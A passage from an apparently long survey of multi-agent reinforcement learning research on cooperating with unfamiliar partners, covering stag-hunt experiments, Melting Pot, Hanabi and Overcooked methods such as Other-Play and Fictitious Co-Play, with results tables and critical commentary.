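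The high scores are good evidence that some agents could cooperate with a Focused partner while limiting their losses with a Random one. Nica and colleagues' separate tests with each script are the clearest evidence that an agent responded to the type of partner it had met. No preserved run is labelled as a match between two teams' entries, or as a match with a person or a new type of partner. The contest therefore does not show whether any entry could work with a partner it had not prepared for. Xiong and colleagues left that question to future research.

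A cross-play tournament would largely have shown how well the agents cooperated with new partners, provided that Microsoft first froze the submitted agents so that nobody could adapt them to the others. Even with only the 12 teams on the leaderboard and 100 games per pair, each agent's average would have come from 1,100 games.

The pairings would need care because several entries may have behaved much like the Focused script, since ParSys named two of its runs "Enhanced AStar". An agent could do well with such partners without handling anything new, so Microsoft would have needed held-out scripts that differed from both published ones. One could chase the pig but hesitate or take detours. Another could head for an exit unless the player approached the pig within the first few steps. Whether it cooperated would then depend on the player, which was not true of Microsoft's scripts.

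Even a perfect agent would do badly with a partner like CollaMind's, so the organisers would have had to compare each agent's score with the score of a best response to the same partner. If HogRider came close to the best response with Microsoft's scripts but fell far below it with the hesitant helper, it would have learned to tell two scripts apart but not to recognise help in general. If it came close with both, that would be some evidence of a broader skill.

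Human partners would test an agent differently from scripted ones, because people react to what they believe about the agent. *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* describes an earlier experiment with a simplified Pig Chase, in which researchers told participants that their AI partner had learned by observing people of a particular race. How well participants did depended on the combination of that description and their own race. An agent's score with one group of people might therefore not carry over to another group, or even to the same people if they were told something different about the agent.

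Microsoft and its co-organisers planned their next contest to come closer to testing how agents play with new partners. According to *The Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in MalmÖ (MARLÖ) Competition*, entries would meet in round-robin leagues, on versions of three games that the organisers kept secret until after the deadline. The paper argues that this would require agents "not to overfit to their opponents". But each league would rank entries by their total score over all the tasks, so a low rank could be due to an unfamiliar partner, an unfamiliar map or a hard game.

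The contest drew 133 participants, and a team from Bielefeld University won with an agent that imitated recorded actions of human players. In Microsoft Research's *Winners announced in multi-agent reinforcement learning challenge*, the team's supervisor, Andrew Melnik, said the hardest part was the changing appearance of objects, scenery, weather and light, and did not mention unfamiliar partners. Hofmann described generalising across both tasks and agents as "very hard and nowhere near solved". The announcement doesn't include scores for individual pairings, so it doesn't show how much of that difficulty came from the partners.

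## Simulated stag hunts with learning agents and held-out partners

In papers on simulated stag hunts, "cooperation" can mean either learning to hunt the stag with training partners or playing well with partners the agent first meets after training. Researchers have several ways to produce the first result but fewer tests of the second, and an agent that does well at one can do badly at the other.

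### Why learners settle on hares

Independent learners each adjust their policy to their own rewards. If two of them play a single-choice stag hunt and both start below the belief threshold, they gradually shift towards hunting hares, as a large population does.

In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) calculated an upper limit on how often two players reach the joint hunt when they learn by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes Village People's REINFORCE. In their example, each player earns 4 points for a joint hunt. A player who takes a hare gets 3 if the partner hunts and 1 if not, while a lone hunter loses points. Each player's initial chance of hunting is drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%, and the pair can reach the joint hunt only if at least one player starts above a threshold that depends on the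 lone hunter's loss. With a loss of 5, the threshold is 86% and the pair succeeds at most 27% of the time. With a loss of 50, the threshold is 98% and the pair succeeds at most 4% of the time.

Those penalties are far harsher than the Malmo contest's payoffs, where the threshold was only 20%. On a grid, however, agents can fail to learn to hunt the stag even when the reward is high, because they have to reach it together. In Monster-Hunt, which Tang and colleagues ran on a 5 by 5 grid, two players who catch a monster together get 5 points each, a player who meets it alone loses 2, and an apple is worth 2. A player who meets the monster gains points on average only if the partner is there at least 29% of the time. Two players who wander at random over 25 squares share a square about 4% of the time, and at that rate a player loses about 1.7 points on average per meeting with the monster. The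 players therefore learn to avoid it before they have had much chance to discover what a joint catch is worth.

Tang and colleagues adapted this game from *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017). In the original game, the stag also moves towards the nearest player. When Peysakhovich and Lerer made it run away instead, their agents never learned to hunt it, because exploring players were unlikely to step on it at the same moment.

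### Valuing the partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer's remedy was to make agents prosocial, which means that they value their partner's reward as well as their own. The agent learns from

(1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward,

where α is 0 for a selfish agent and 0.5 for one that weighs both players equally.

In their single-choice game, the payoff is 2 for hunting together and always 1 for foraging, while the payoff for hunting alone varies. The table shows how confident an agent must be that its partner will hunt before hunting is worthwhile.

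| Payoff for hunting alone | Threshold for a selfish agent | Threshold with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| −1 | 67% | 33% |
| −4 | 83% | 42% |
| −9 | 91% | 45% |

If an agent gives both players equal weight, the threshold stays below 50% no matter how low a lone hunter's reward is. When the partner is equally likely to hunt or forage, the agent risks hunting alone if it hunts and leaving its partner to hunt alone if it forages. It values these two outcomes equally, so they cancel out. That leaves a choice between hunting together and foraging together, and hunting together gives a higher reward. Equal weights therefore make the joint hunt risk-dominant in any stag hunt of this form.

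Making just one agent prosocial can help both. Suppose that a lone hunter gets −1, that each agent's initial belief about the chance that the other will hunt is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that each agent updates this belief after seeing what the other does. If both agents start above their thresholds, they are certain to end up hunting. The chance of this is one in nine for two selfish agents, two in nine if one is prosocial, and four in nine if both are. When one agent starts above its threshold and the other below, the outcome depends on how they learn. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's simulations of this game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two.

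A single prosocial agent had less influence in larger groups. With five players on a star-shaped network, a prosocial agent at the centre greatly improved the chance that everyone would hunt, but one such agent made little difference when everyone played with everyone else. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried a game in which five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5 and the lowest effort determines the group's prize. Coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial.

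A single prosocial agent also helped little in the grid stag hunt. During early exploration, the player that the stag is chasing is the most likely to step on it, usually with no partner nearby. That player learns to avoid the stag even if it is prosocial, and a selfish partner has no reason to help. If both players are prosocial, the partner shares the loss and has a reason to join the hunt. One prosocial agent helped more in Harvest, a game in which a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it and a mature plant gives 2 points to both players. An agent that waits for plants to mature makes it easy for its partner to learn to wait too.

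In all these experiments, the agents learned alongside the partners they were scored with, so no partner was held out. Peysakhovich and Lerer's argument depends on this, because the prosocial agent gains by encouraging its partner to hunt the stag as the partner learns. They advise playing selfishly if the partner can't adapt enough.

### Randomising the rewards

Tang and colleagues instead changed the game's rewards during training, because a strategy that is hard to discover under one set of rewards may be easy to discover under another. They drew several sets of rewards at random, trained a pair of agents on each, and scored every pair under the original rewards. They kept the best pair and, if necessary, trained it further in the original game. For the single-choice stag hunt, they proved that *N* random draws find the joint hunt with probability at least 1 − 0.6^*N*, which is 92% for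 five draws and over 99% for ten.

Another test used a ten-round stag hunt in which a lone hunter lost 50 points a round. After ordinary training, both players took hares, for a combined score of 20. Agents trained with a reward of 4 for a joint hunt and 0 for everything else reached a combined 74.8 out of a possible 80 under the original rules. In Monster-Hunt, training with altered rewards produced players that first met and then approached the monster together. Making both agents prosocial was less effective.

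Some of the benefit of reward randomisation may come from training many pairs and keeping the best. Tang and colleagues checked this in a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Under the standard rules, reward randomisation scored 4.3, and the best of an equal number of ordinary training runs scored 3.8. When players lost no points for being eaten, the scores were 8.9 and 3.3.

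Randomisation requires the designer to control both players' training and know which events to reward. It is a good way to find the joint hunt in self-play, but a new partner may have settled on a different equilibrium.

### New partners of familiar kinds

Tang and colleagues also used their varied strategies as training partners for an adaptive agent, which had a recurrent memory and had to work out its partner's strategy from the partner's moves. In Monster-Hunt, they trained the agent with four policies and tested it with four others. Both sets covered the same four kinds of behaviour: chasing the monster, chasing it while avoiding the other player, seeking a joint catch, and eating only apples.

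The agent averaged 20.9 joint catches per game with the cooperative partner, which sought them, and 2.7 with the apple eater. It ate 13.6 apples with the apple eater and 3.3 with the cooperative partner, so it responded to the difference between them. With the partner that simply chased the monster, it averaged 16.3 joint catches, but the standard deviation across three training runs was 19.2, so the adaptation was unreliable.

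Partners with hand-written strategies were a harder test in the ten-round stag hunt. The next table converts the agent's average choices into points, assuming the test kept the original payoffs, including the loss of 50 for hunting the stag alone.

| Partner | Rounds in which the agent hunted stag | Agent's expected score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hunts stag | 9.3 | 39 | 40 |
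| Always takes hares | 3.6 | −174 | 10 |
| Chooses at random | 5.4 | −114 | 20 |

On these payoffs, the agent successfully exploited only the partner that always hunts, although Tang and colleagues conclude that it exploited all the hand-written partners. It hunted less often with the hare hunter, but even one lone hunt loses more than the agent can earn back in the whole match. The hand-written partners also included Tit-for-Tat, which hunts in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With this partner the agent hunted in 7.3 of the ten rounds, when hunting in all of them would have been best. This is some evidence that it could cooperate with a kind of partner absent from its training, though the results again varied widely between runs.

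In a test in Agar.io, the partner's behavior changed halfway through the game. When a cooperative partner became competitive, the adaptive agent scored 0.7 in the second half, close to the 0.8 of an agent trained only for competition. When a competitive partner became cooperative, it scored 2.5, while an agent trained only for cooperation scored 3.6. The adaptive agent seems to have been quicker to protect itself than to cooperate, although the differences are not large compared with the variation between runs.

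### MARLÖ's three games

In MARLÖ, the 2018 successor to the Malmo contest, entrants' agents played each other. Besides Mob Chase, its version of Pig Chase, it included two team games. In Build Battle, two teams competed to build a given structure, and players earned 0.2 points for each block they placed correctly and lost 0.2 for each mistake. In Treasure Hunt, teams of collectors and fighters tried to bring a treasure out of a dungeon. A winning team's players could earn 0.75 points each, but if anyone on a team died, the whole team lost a point.

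According to *The Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in MalmÖ (MARLÖ) Competition*, entrants received default agents to practise against and could vary the weather, the blocks, the size of the play area and the number of creatures. The best teams in each league advanced to the next stage, until a final league decided the winner.

A team's total score over all three games was a poor measure of cooperation in a stag hunt. Cornering the mob earned as many points as placing five blocks correctly, so unless the organisers rescaled the scores, a good builder that always left the mob's pen could finish ahead of a good hunter. The Bielefeld team's win is therefore weak evidence of how well the entries hunted with strangers. A clearer test would keep the game the same and change only the other players.

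### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes such a test, built at DeepMind and Google Brain. Melting Pot has 21 games and more than 80 test scenarios. Developers can train a group of agents in a game for as long as they like. In a test scenario, some of those agents play the same game with a background population, a set of agents that Leibo and colleagues trained separately and kept out of the developers' training. The tested agents cannot update their policies, but they can use their memory of the current game.

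Some scenarios put one or two tested agents among a majority of strangers to see whether the tested agents can fit in with the strangers' conventions. Others add a few strangers to a group that trained together. A third kind fills every place with copies of one tested agent, which shows whether that agent relies on others to do a different job.

In the stag-hunt game, eight players move around and collect stag and hare tokens. When one player fires a beam at another, both receive payoffs that depend on the tokens they hold. Two players with only stag tokens get 4 points each, a player with only hare tokens always gets 2, and a player with only stag tokens gets nothing against a partner with only hares. The belief threshold is therefore one half. A mixed collection counts as a mixed strategy, so a player with three stags and one hare gets 3.5 points against a player with only stags, who gets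 3. Players can't see each other's tokens, so they have to watch what the others pick up.

After each encounter, the game removes the player with the lower payoff for 200 of its 1,000 steps. In a tie, it removes the player who was hit. Two stag hunters who meet each earn 4 points, but only the one who fired can keep earning during those 200 steps.

The game has three scenarios with strangers. In one, a tested agent joins seven players who mostly play stag, and in another it joins seven who mostly play hare. In the third, two tested agents join six "grim reciprocators", who play stag until a partner plays hare and then play hare with everyone for the rest of the game.

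Because the scenarios differ in how much an agent can earn, Leibo and colleagues rescale the results:

score = (agent's return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return).

An "exploiter", an agent trained directly in the test scenario, usually earns the highest return, and an agent that acts at random usually earns the lowest. This holds for all three stag-hunt scenarios. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: A3C, an established method; V-MPO, a newer one; and OPRE, which is designed for games with several agents. They trained a selfish version of each and a prosocial version that shared rewards among the players. The table gives the average return per game, with the rescaled score in brackets.

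| Agent | With training partners | Among stag hunters | Among hare hunters | Among grim reciprocators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 29.8 | 34.2 (0.50) | 28.6 (0.51) | 39.3 (0.71) |
| A3C, prosocial | 26.0 | 20.9 (0.29) | 6.6 (0.10) | 24.0 (0.40) |
| OPRE | 29.5 | 34.1 (0.50) | 26.4 (0.47) | 40.4 (0.73) |
| OPRE, prosocial | 41.6 | 16.4 (0.22) | 2.4 (0.02) | 27.7 (0.48) |
| V-MPO | 26.8 | 29.8 (0.43) | 20.8 (0.37) | 33.0 (0.58) |
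| V-MPO, prosocial | 25.4 | 18.1 (0.24) | 3.7 (0.05) | 25.7 (0.44) |
| Exploiter | – | 65.9 (1) | 54.4 (1) | 53.8 (1) |
| Random | 1.2 | 2.7 (0) | 1.3 (0) | 4.0 (0) |

The prosocial OPRE agents did best with their training partners and worst among both stag hunters and hare hunters. Among hare hunters, their return fell by 94%, to little more than a random agent's. Leibo and colleagues explain that prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Peysakhovich and Lerer's method can therefore help a group learn to hunt stag together but still produce agents that keep hunting stag with unfamiliar partners who never join them.

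That explanation doesn't account for the poor results among stag hunters, who had nothing to gain by taking hares. The removal rule may be responsible, because agents that share rewards have no reason in training to care which of two players the game removes. Leibo and colleagues estimate that a game typically has four rounds of collecting and meeting. An agent that always hunted the stag but never fired first would have one encounter per round and earn about 16 points, close to what the prosocial OPRE agent earned. The OPRE agent may have cooperated well with strangers and lost points by firing too slowly.

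The selfish agents' scores of about one half are also hard to interpret, because returns depend on both an agent's choice of prey and its skill with the beam. Among hare hunters, the best choice is to take hares, which are worth 2 points per encounter. At that rate, the exploiter's 54.4 points amount to about 27 encounters and A3C's 28.6 to about 14. A3C could have chosen correctly every time and still scored 0.51, because it had about half as many encounters.

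Comparing training and test returns can be misleading. A3C earned more with unfamiliar stag hunters than with its training partners, but only about half of what the exploiter earned with the same hunters.

### Modelling the partner during play

Melting Pot's first agents had to learn through training that unfamiliar partners might behave differently. Other designers, including HogRider's, build an explicit model of the partner into the agent. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents HOP, an agent that infers what the other players are trying to catch and plans accordingly.

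HOP plays a four-player stag hunt. Catching a stag takes at least two players, who split its 10 points equally. A player can catch a hare alone for 1 point. Players leave the game after making a catch, and the game lasts at most 30 steps. One version has four hares and one stag. The other has four hares and two stags but ends five steps after the first catch.

For each of the other players, HOP keeps a probability that the player is after a stag or a hare. Within a game, it updates this probability by Bayes' rule after every move, using a neural network that predicts how a player with each goal would move. Between games, it updates its starting belief:

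new starting belief = α × old starting belief + (1 − α) × goal seen in the last game,

where the last term is 1 for the goal the player pursued and 0 for the other. Suppose α is 0.9 and HOP begins 80% sure that a player hunts stag. If that player takes a hare in ten games running, the starting belief falls to 28%. To choose a move, HOP draws a goal for each player from its current beliefs, searches through possible continuations of the game, and repeats this with new draws. It then favours moves with high average results.

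Huang and colleagues trained HOP in self-play, then placed it with three players of another type for 2,400 steps and scored only the last 600. Since a game lasts at most 30 steps, HOP played at least 60 games with its new partners before scoring began, and it could keep learning during those games. This tests fast adaptation, which is easier than zero-shot coordination.

The next table compares HOP with A3C. A score of 1 matches the paper's reference agent, called the oracle, and a score of 0 matches the lowest result among the other methods and a random player. LOLA is a learning algorithm that accounts for its partners' learning.

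| Three partners | HOP, one stag | A3C, one stag | HOP, two stags | A3C, two stags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Prosocial A3C | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Always hunt stag | 0.74 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Act at random | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Always take hares | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

HOP did well with most partners, including random players, who had no consistent goal for it to infer. It did worst with hare hunters. Self-play had trained it to expect stag hunters, and although its beliefs shifted toward hare hunting, it achieved only about half of the possible improvement in the game with one stag and about a third in the game with two.

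A3C's results suggest that an agent's score with new partners depends heavily on the habits it learned in self-play. In the one-stag game, A3C learned mainly to take hares, and it matched the oracle when its partners also took hares. In the two-stag game, it learned to hunt stag and scored only 0.25 with hare hunters. This is not a controlled comparison, because the games differ in other ways, but it fits the Melting Pot result that agents trained to hunt together can do badly among players who don't.

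HOP also needs its designers to list the possible goals. It had never played with the test partners, but most of them pursued one of the two goals on the list. The experiment was therefore more a test of recognising familiar goals in unfamiliar players than of coping with a goal nobody had anticipated.

*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes MRDG, an agent that does not rely on a fixed list of goals. MRDG trains with partners drawn from a growing pool of stored policies and keeps a memory of their observations and actions. During play, it searches this memory for situations like the present one and retrieves the action each partner took most often. A second network converts these actions into part of the agent's policy network, so the policy can change from moment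 to moment without further training.

Wang and colleagues tested MRDG on six Melting Pot games, with partners that followed fixed policies. In the stag hunt, it averaged 14.6 points over four training runs. RPM, an earlier method that also trains agents with stored policies but has no retrieval step, averaged 13.7. The standard deviations were 1.3 and 2.2, so the gap is about 0.7 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. Two other methods designed for unfamiliar teammates scored 2.6 and 2.4. These are raw rewards, so we can use them to rank the methods but not to tell how close any of them came to a best response.

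The variety of training partners seems to have mattered a great deal. MRDG's score fell from 14.6 to 7.9 without its pool of policies. It also fell, to 7.0, without the network that rewrites the policy, but RPM, which has no such network, scored nearly as high as the full MRDG. The advantage of modelling partners was clearer in the prisoner's dilemma, where MRDG scored 12.3 and RPM 9.8, a gap of more than three standard errors.

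## Hanabi and Overcooked: training for partners never met

Most direct tests of cooperation with unfamiliar partners use common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same payoff. These games test whether an agent can work out how to cooperate with a partner, but not whether it can tell if the partner intends to cooperate. Researchers have mostly used the card game Hanabi and a simplified version of the video game Overcooked.

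### Two games without a hare

In Hanabi, players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. Each correct card earns the team a point, up to 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or rank. The game ends early after three mistakes. Some researchers then let the team keep its points, while others score the game as zero, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

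*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) compared learning agents with hand-written ones and found that learners from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the research version of Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, scoop the soup into a dish and deliver it, which gives both of them 20 points. There are five standard kitchens. In Coordination Ring, for example, the cooks share a narrow loop and collide unless they go round it the same way. In Forced Coordination, neither can deliver a soup without the other. In Counter Circuit, the fastest method is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them round it.

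Neither Hanabi nor Overcooked has a safe private option like the hare in the stag hunt. In most of the Overcooked kitchens, a cook can ignore the other and make soup alone, but the partner receives the same 20 points.

### A private code, and how Other-Play prevents it

The following invented game shows how self-play creates conventions that outsiders can't follow. A face-down card is equally likely to be good or bad. One player, the guide, has seen it, and the guide's partner must play or discard it. Both gain 10 points if the partner plays a good card or discards a bad one, and both lose 10 otherwise. Before the partner decides, the guide can flash a red or blue lamp with no penalty, or turn the card face up, which makes both players lose 3 points.

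Two lamp codes work perfectly. Red can mean "play" and blue "discard", or the reverse. Copies that train together find one of the codes by chance, and each success makes them more likely to use it again, until they score 10 every time. Another training run is equally likely to settle on the other code. Two agents from separate runs score 10 if their codes match and −10 if they don't, an average of 0. They would score 7 by turning the card face up, but they have no reason to learn this in self-play, where the lamp scores 10.

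Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes such codes useless during training. It relabels parts of the game that could be swapped without affecting the score. Here, it would swap red and blue for one player in half of the training games. A lamp code then scores 10 in half the games and −10 in the other half, while turning the card face up scores 7 in all of them, so that is the best rule to learn. In symbols, Other-Play looks for the policy π that maximises

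the average of *U*(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ,

where φ(π) is the same policy with its labels changed. In the lever game from the first section, this led separately trained agents to the one lever that was different, and they scored 0.9.

In Hanabi the labels are the five colours. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) notes that these can be rearranged in 120 ways. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and paired agents trained with the same method. Some agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, discardable or unknown.

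| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely lowered self-play scores and raised cross-play scores sixfold. But the prediction task alone did slightly better, so colour codes were not the only reason agents failed with unfamiliar partners. Relabelling also can't remove a convention that treats all colours alike. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card, and it was the worst partner in its group.

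Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Three mistakes end the game, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that the best hand-written agents had averaged 15 with people, and that pairs of people on a Hanabi website average 17.

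The self-play agent in this trial had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents trained the same way except for the random seed, the number that determines chance events in training. Its high score with near-identical agents was therefore a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

A more basic objection is that someone has to specify for the algorithm which relabellings are harmless. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* notes that finding them is computationally hard in general, and offers a method that doesn't need them. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead presents a method that learns transformations beyond exact relabellings.

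### Training with a model of people

To prepare an agent for human partners more directly, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and divided them into two halves. They trained a network on each half to predict what the players did in each situation, a technique called behaviour cloning. One network served as a training partner for a reinforcement learning agent, and the other stood in for an unfamiliar person in tests.

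The resulting agent did much better with the stand-in than agents that trained only with copies of themselves or with a population of other learners. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation.

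People probably narrowed the gap by adapting during the game, which the stand-in could not do. In one kitchen, the self-play agents kept trying to deliver soup by one route even when a person was standing in the way, and the people learned to move. In Coordination Ring, the agents tried to go round in one particular direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the cloned partner helped only because its erratic behavior led the agent into a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, because agents trained with a population of partners should also have met more situations, yet had the same problem. They suggested testing this explanation by training one agent on many kitchens, which another group did six years later.

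### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) argued in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that an agent would not need recordings of people if its training partners were varied enough. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps.

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play. They differ only in their random seeds, but can settle on different conventions.
2. Save each agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners of low, medium and high skill, at no extra training cost.
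3. Freeze all 96 and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random. This agent learns a best response to the whole pool.

Freezing the partners forces the new agent to do all the adapting, as it would with a partner who insists on one direction round the ring. If the partners kept learning, they would adjust to the new agent, and the group could drift towards a shared convention.

To find out which differences between partners helped, Strouse and colleagues removed the earlier versions from the pool or gave the 32 agents different network designs. The table shows average deliveries per game across the five kitchens.

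| Test partner | Full method | Final versions only | Final versions, varied networks | All versions, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| Held-out self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.4 |

Including earlier versions in the pool made the largest difference, and varying the networks helped only when those versions were left out. The result for untrained partners is unsurprising, since the pool contained similar ones. The result in the first row is more interesting because the pool contained no imitation of a person. Part of the reason may be that people, like unskilled agents but unlike finished self-play agents, stand still much of the time.

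In an online trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. They delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any other, including one trained with a model that imitated human players, and they preferred it as a partner. Removing the earlier versions from its training again lowered the score. The comparison with human data was not very demanding, because Strouse and colleagues had recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data for the training partner. The trial therefore does not show that human data is unnecessary when there is plenty of it.

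The Fictitious Co-Play pool also lacked partners with preferences of their own, and all of them had trained for the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who prefers to cook tomato soup in a kitchen that also has onions. The agent trained with that pool added onions to the tomatoes anyway, which made the soup worthless. The paper therefore recommends training with partners that have varied preferences, even if those preferences lower the score.

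### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations?

Newer work uses these methods mainly as baselines. Since 2025, several papers have questioned the idea behind Fictitious Co-Play, that variety among partners is what matters.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue that most failures in Overcooked have little to do with conventions. A partner who moves at a slightly different pace can put an agent in a situation it has never seen, where it stops making progress. To test this, they had ten agents play in every pairing, saved every tenth situation, and used these as starting points for further training. Each agent still trained only with copies of itself. The table gives average points per game.

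| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Self-play with added starts | Cross-play with added starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The first two kitchens had no gap to explain, so we can learn almost nothing from cross-play there about unfamiliar partners. The added starting situations nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination and more than doubled cross-play scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Gaps of 71 and 44 points remained in those last two kitchens, so Gessler and colleagues go a little far in concluding that Overcooked is unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. The added situations also came from games between different agents,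 so variety among partners entered the training indirectly, but most of the improvement came without the agents ever having to respond to another agent's moves.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran a version of the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. Their agent trained only with itself, but in randomly generated kitchens, of which about 10¹⁷ were possible. An agent that trains in a single kitchen can succeed by memorising a sequence such as "go to the third square and interact", but one that sees a new kitchen every game has to learn what making soup requires. That knowledge should still help when a partner does something unexpected.

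The agent had never seen the five standard kitchens, but in cross-play there it did better than agents that had trained in them, including Fictitious Co-Play. E3T, another method that trains in a single kitchen, is a form of self-play that adds random moves to the partner's behaviour and learns to predict what the partner will do. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T both scored zero on 100 new kitchens, even though these had the same rules and were similar to the kitchens used in training. When Jha and colleagues gave their own agent extra training in one kitchen, it improved there and got worse on the new ones.

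Jha and colleagues also had 40 people play in Coordination Ring and 40 in Counter Circuit. The agent trained across kitchens scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, which had practised in the test kitchens. But people rated it better than E3T, and it collided with them the least. The researchers suggest that an agent that gives way may score less if the person it follows is playing badly.

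### Combining varied kitchens and varied partners

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) is the strongest reply in defense of partner diversity. It used a small game in which two players score only if both go to the same one of two goals, in effect a stag hunt with two stags and no hares. An agent trained with itself over many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, it scored about half as much as an agent that had also trained with a varied pool of partners. The self-play agents had formed private conventions despite practicing in many settings.

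Jha and colleagues had found a much smaller problem in a similar game, in which the two players had to go to different goals. Their agent scored 0.931 with new partners on an unfamiliar map, compared with 0.955 for a perfect response. How far varied settings can replace varied partners seems to depend on the game.

Zhang and colleagues' method repeats the steps of Fictitious Co-Play over randomly generated kitchens, with six partners saved at early, middle and late stages. It also trains the agent to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. In a trial with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, this agent outscored five others, including Fictitious Co-Play and the agent trained across kitchens with only itself.

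This is good evidence for the full method but weaker evidence for varied partners by themselves. The winning agent differed from the one trained only across kitchens in both its partners and its prediction task, and removing the prediction task clearly lowered its cross-play scores. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha's group had tried combining varied partners with varied kitchens using standard networks and did not get good results. The new trial also left out E3T, which had scored highest with people in the same two kitchens in Jha's trial.

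### Which differences help

The amount of variety in a training pool doesn't by itself determine how good the resulting agent will be. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the members of several pools differed in their choices when placed in the same situation, with 0 meaning that all would act alike. Their own pool averaged 0.299 over the standard kitchens, slightly less than Fictitious Co-Play's 0.309 and much less than the 0.429 of CoMeDi, a method designed to produce incompatible conventions. Their agent still scored higher with people than the agents trained by either of those methods, though the kitchens and the prediction task may account for that.

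How the training partners differ seems to matter more. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents in Overcooked with held-out specialists, each of which did only part of the job. Two of them fetched dishes or served soup but never put an onion in the pot. A self-play agent paired with one of these also fetched no onions, so the team made no soup. An agent trained with the paper's own population put about five onions in the pot per game. Another specialist filled the pot but never started it cooking. With this partner, the self-play agent picked up dishes 22 times a game and served no soup. An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play also served none, and the one trained with the paper's population served only 0.7 soups a game. Agents that had trained with partners of many conventions and skill levels could still fail to do the job their partner left undone.

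People may not follow any one convention for long. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), the CoMeDi paper, tested the method with 25 people in Coordination Ring. Of 5,000 situations that arose in play, only 2,349 matched a particular convention with a probability above one half. A pool of consistent partners, however varied, doesn't include anyone who changes direction halfway through a game.

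An agent can also try to identify its partner's strategy while playing, as the contest entries did. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) compared such an agent with a plain best response to a population, the approach used in Fictitious Co-Play. It collected data from 119 people playing four-minute games in three kitchens. With inactive players excluded, the agent that modelled its partner scored significantly higher. A later paper on the method, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), also tests it in simulation with a partner whose policy changes halfway through.

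### Do the test partners resemble the training partners?

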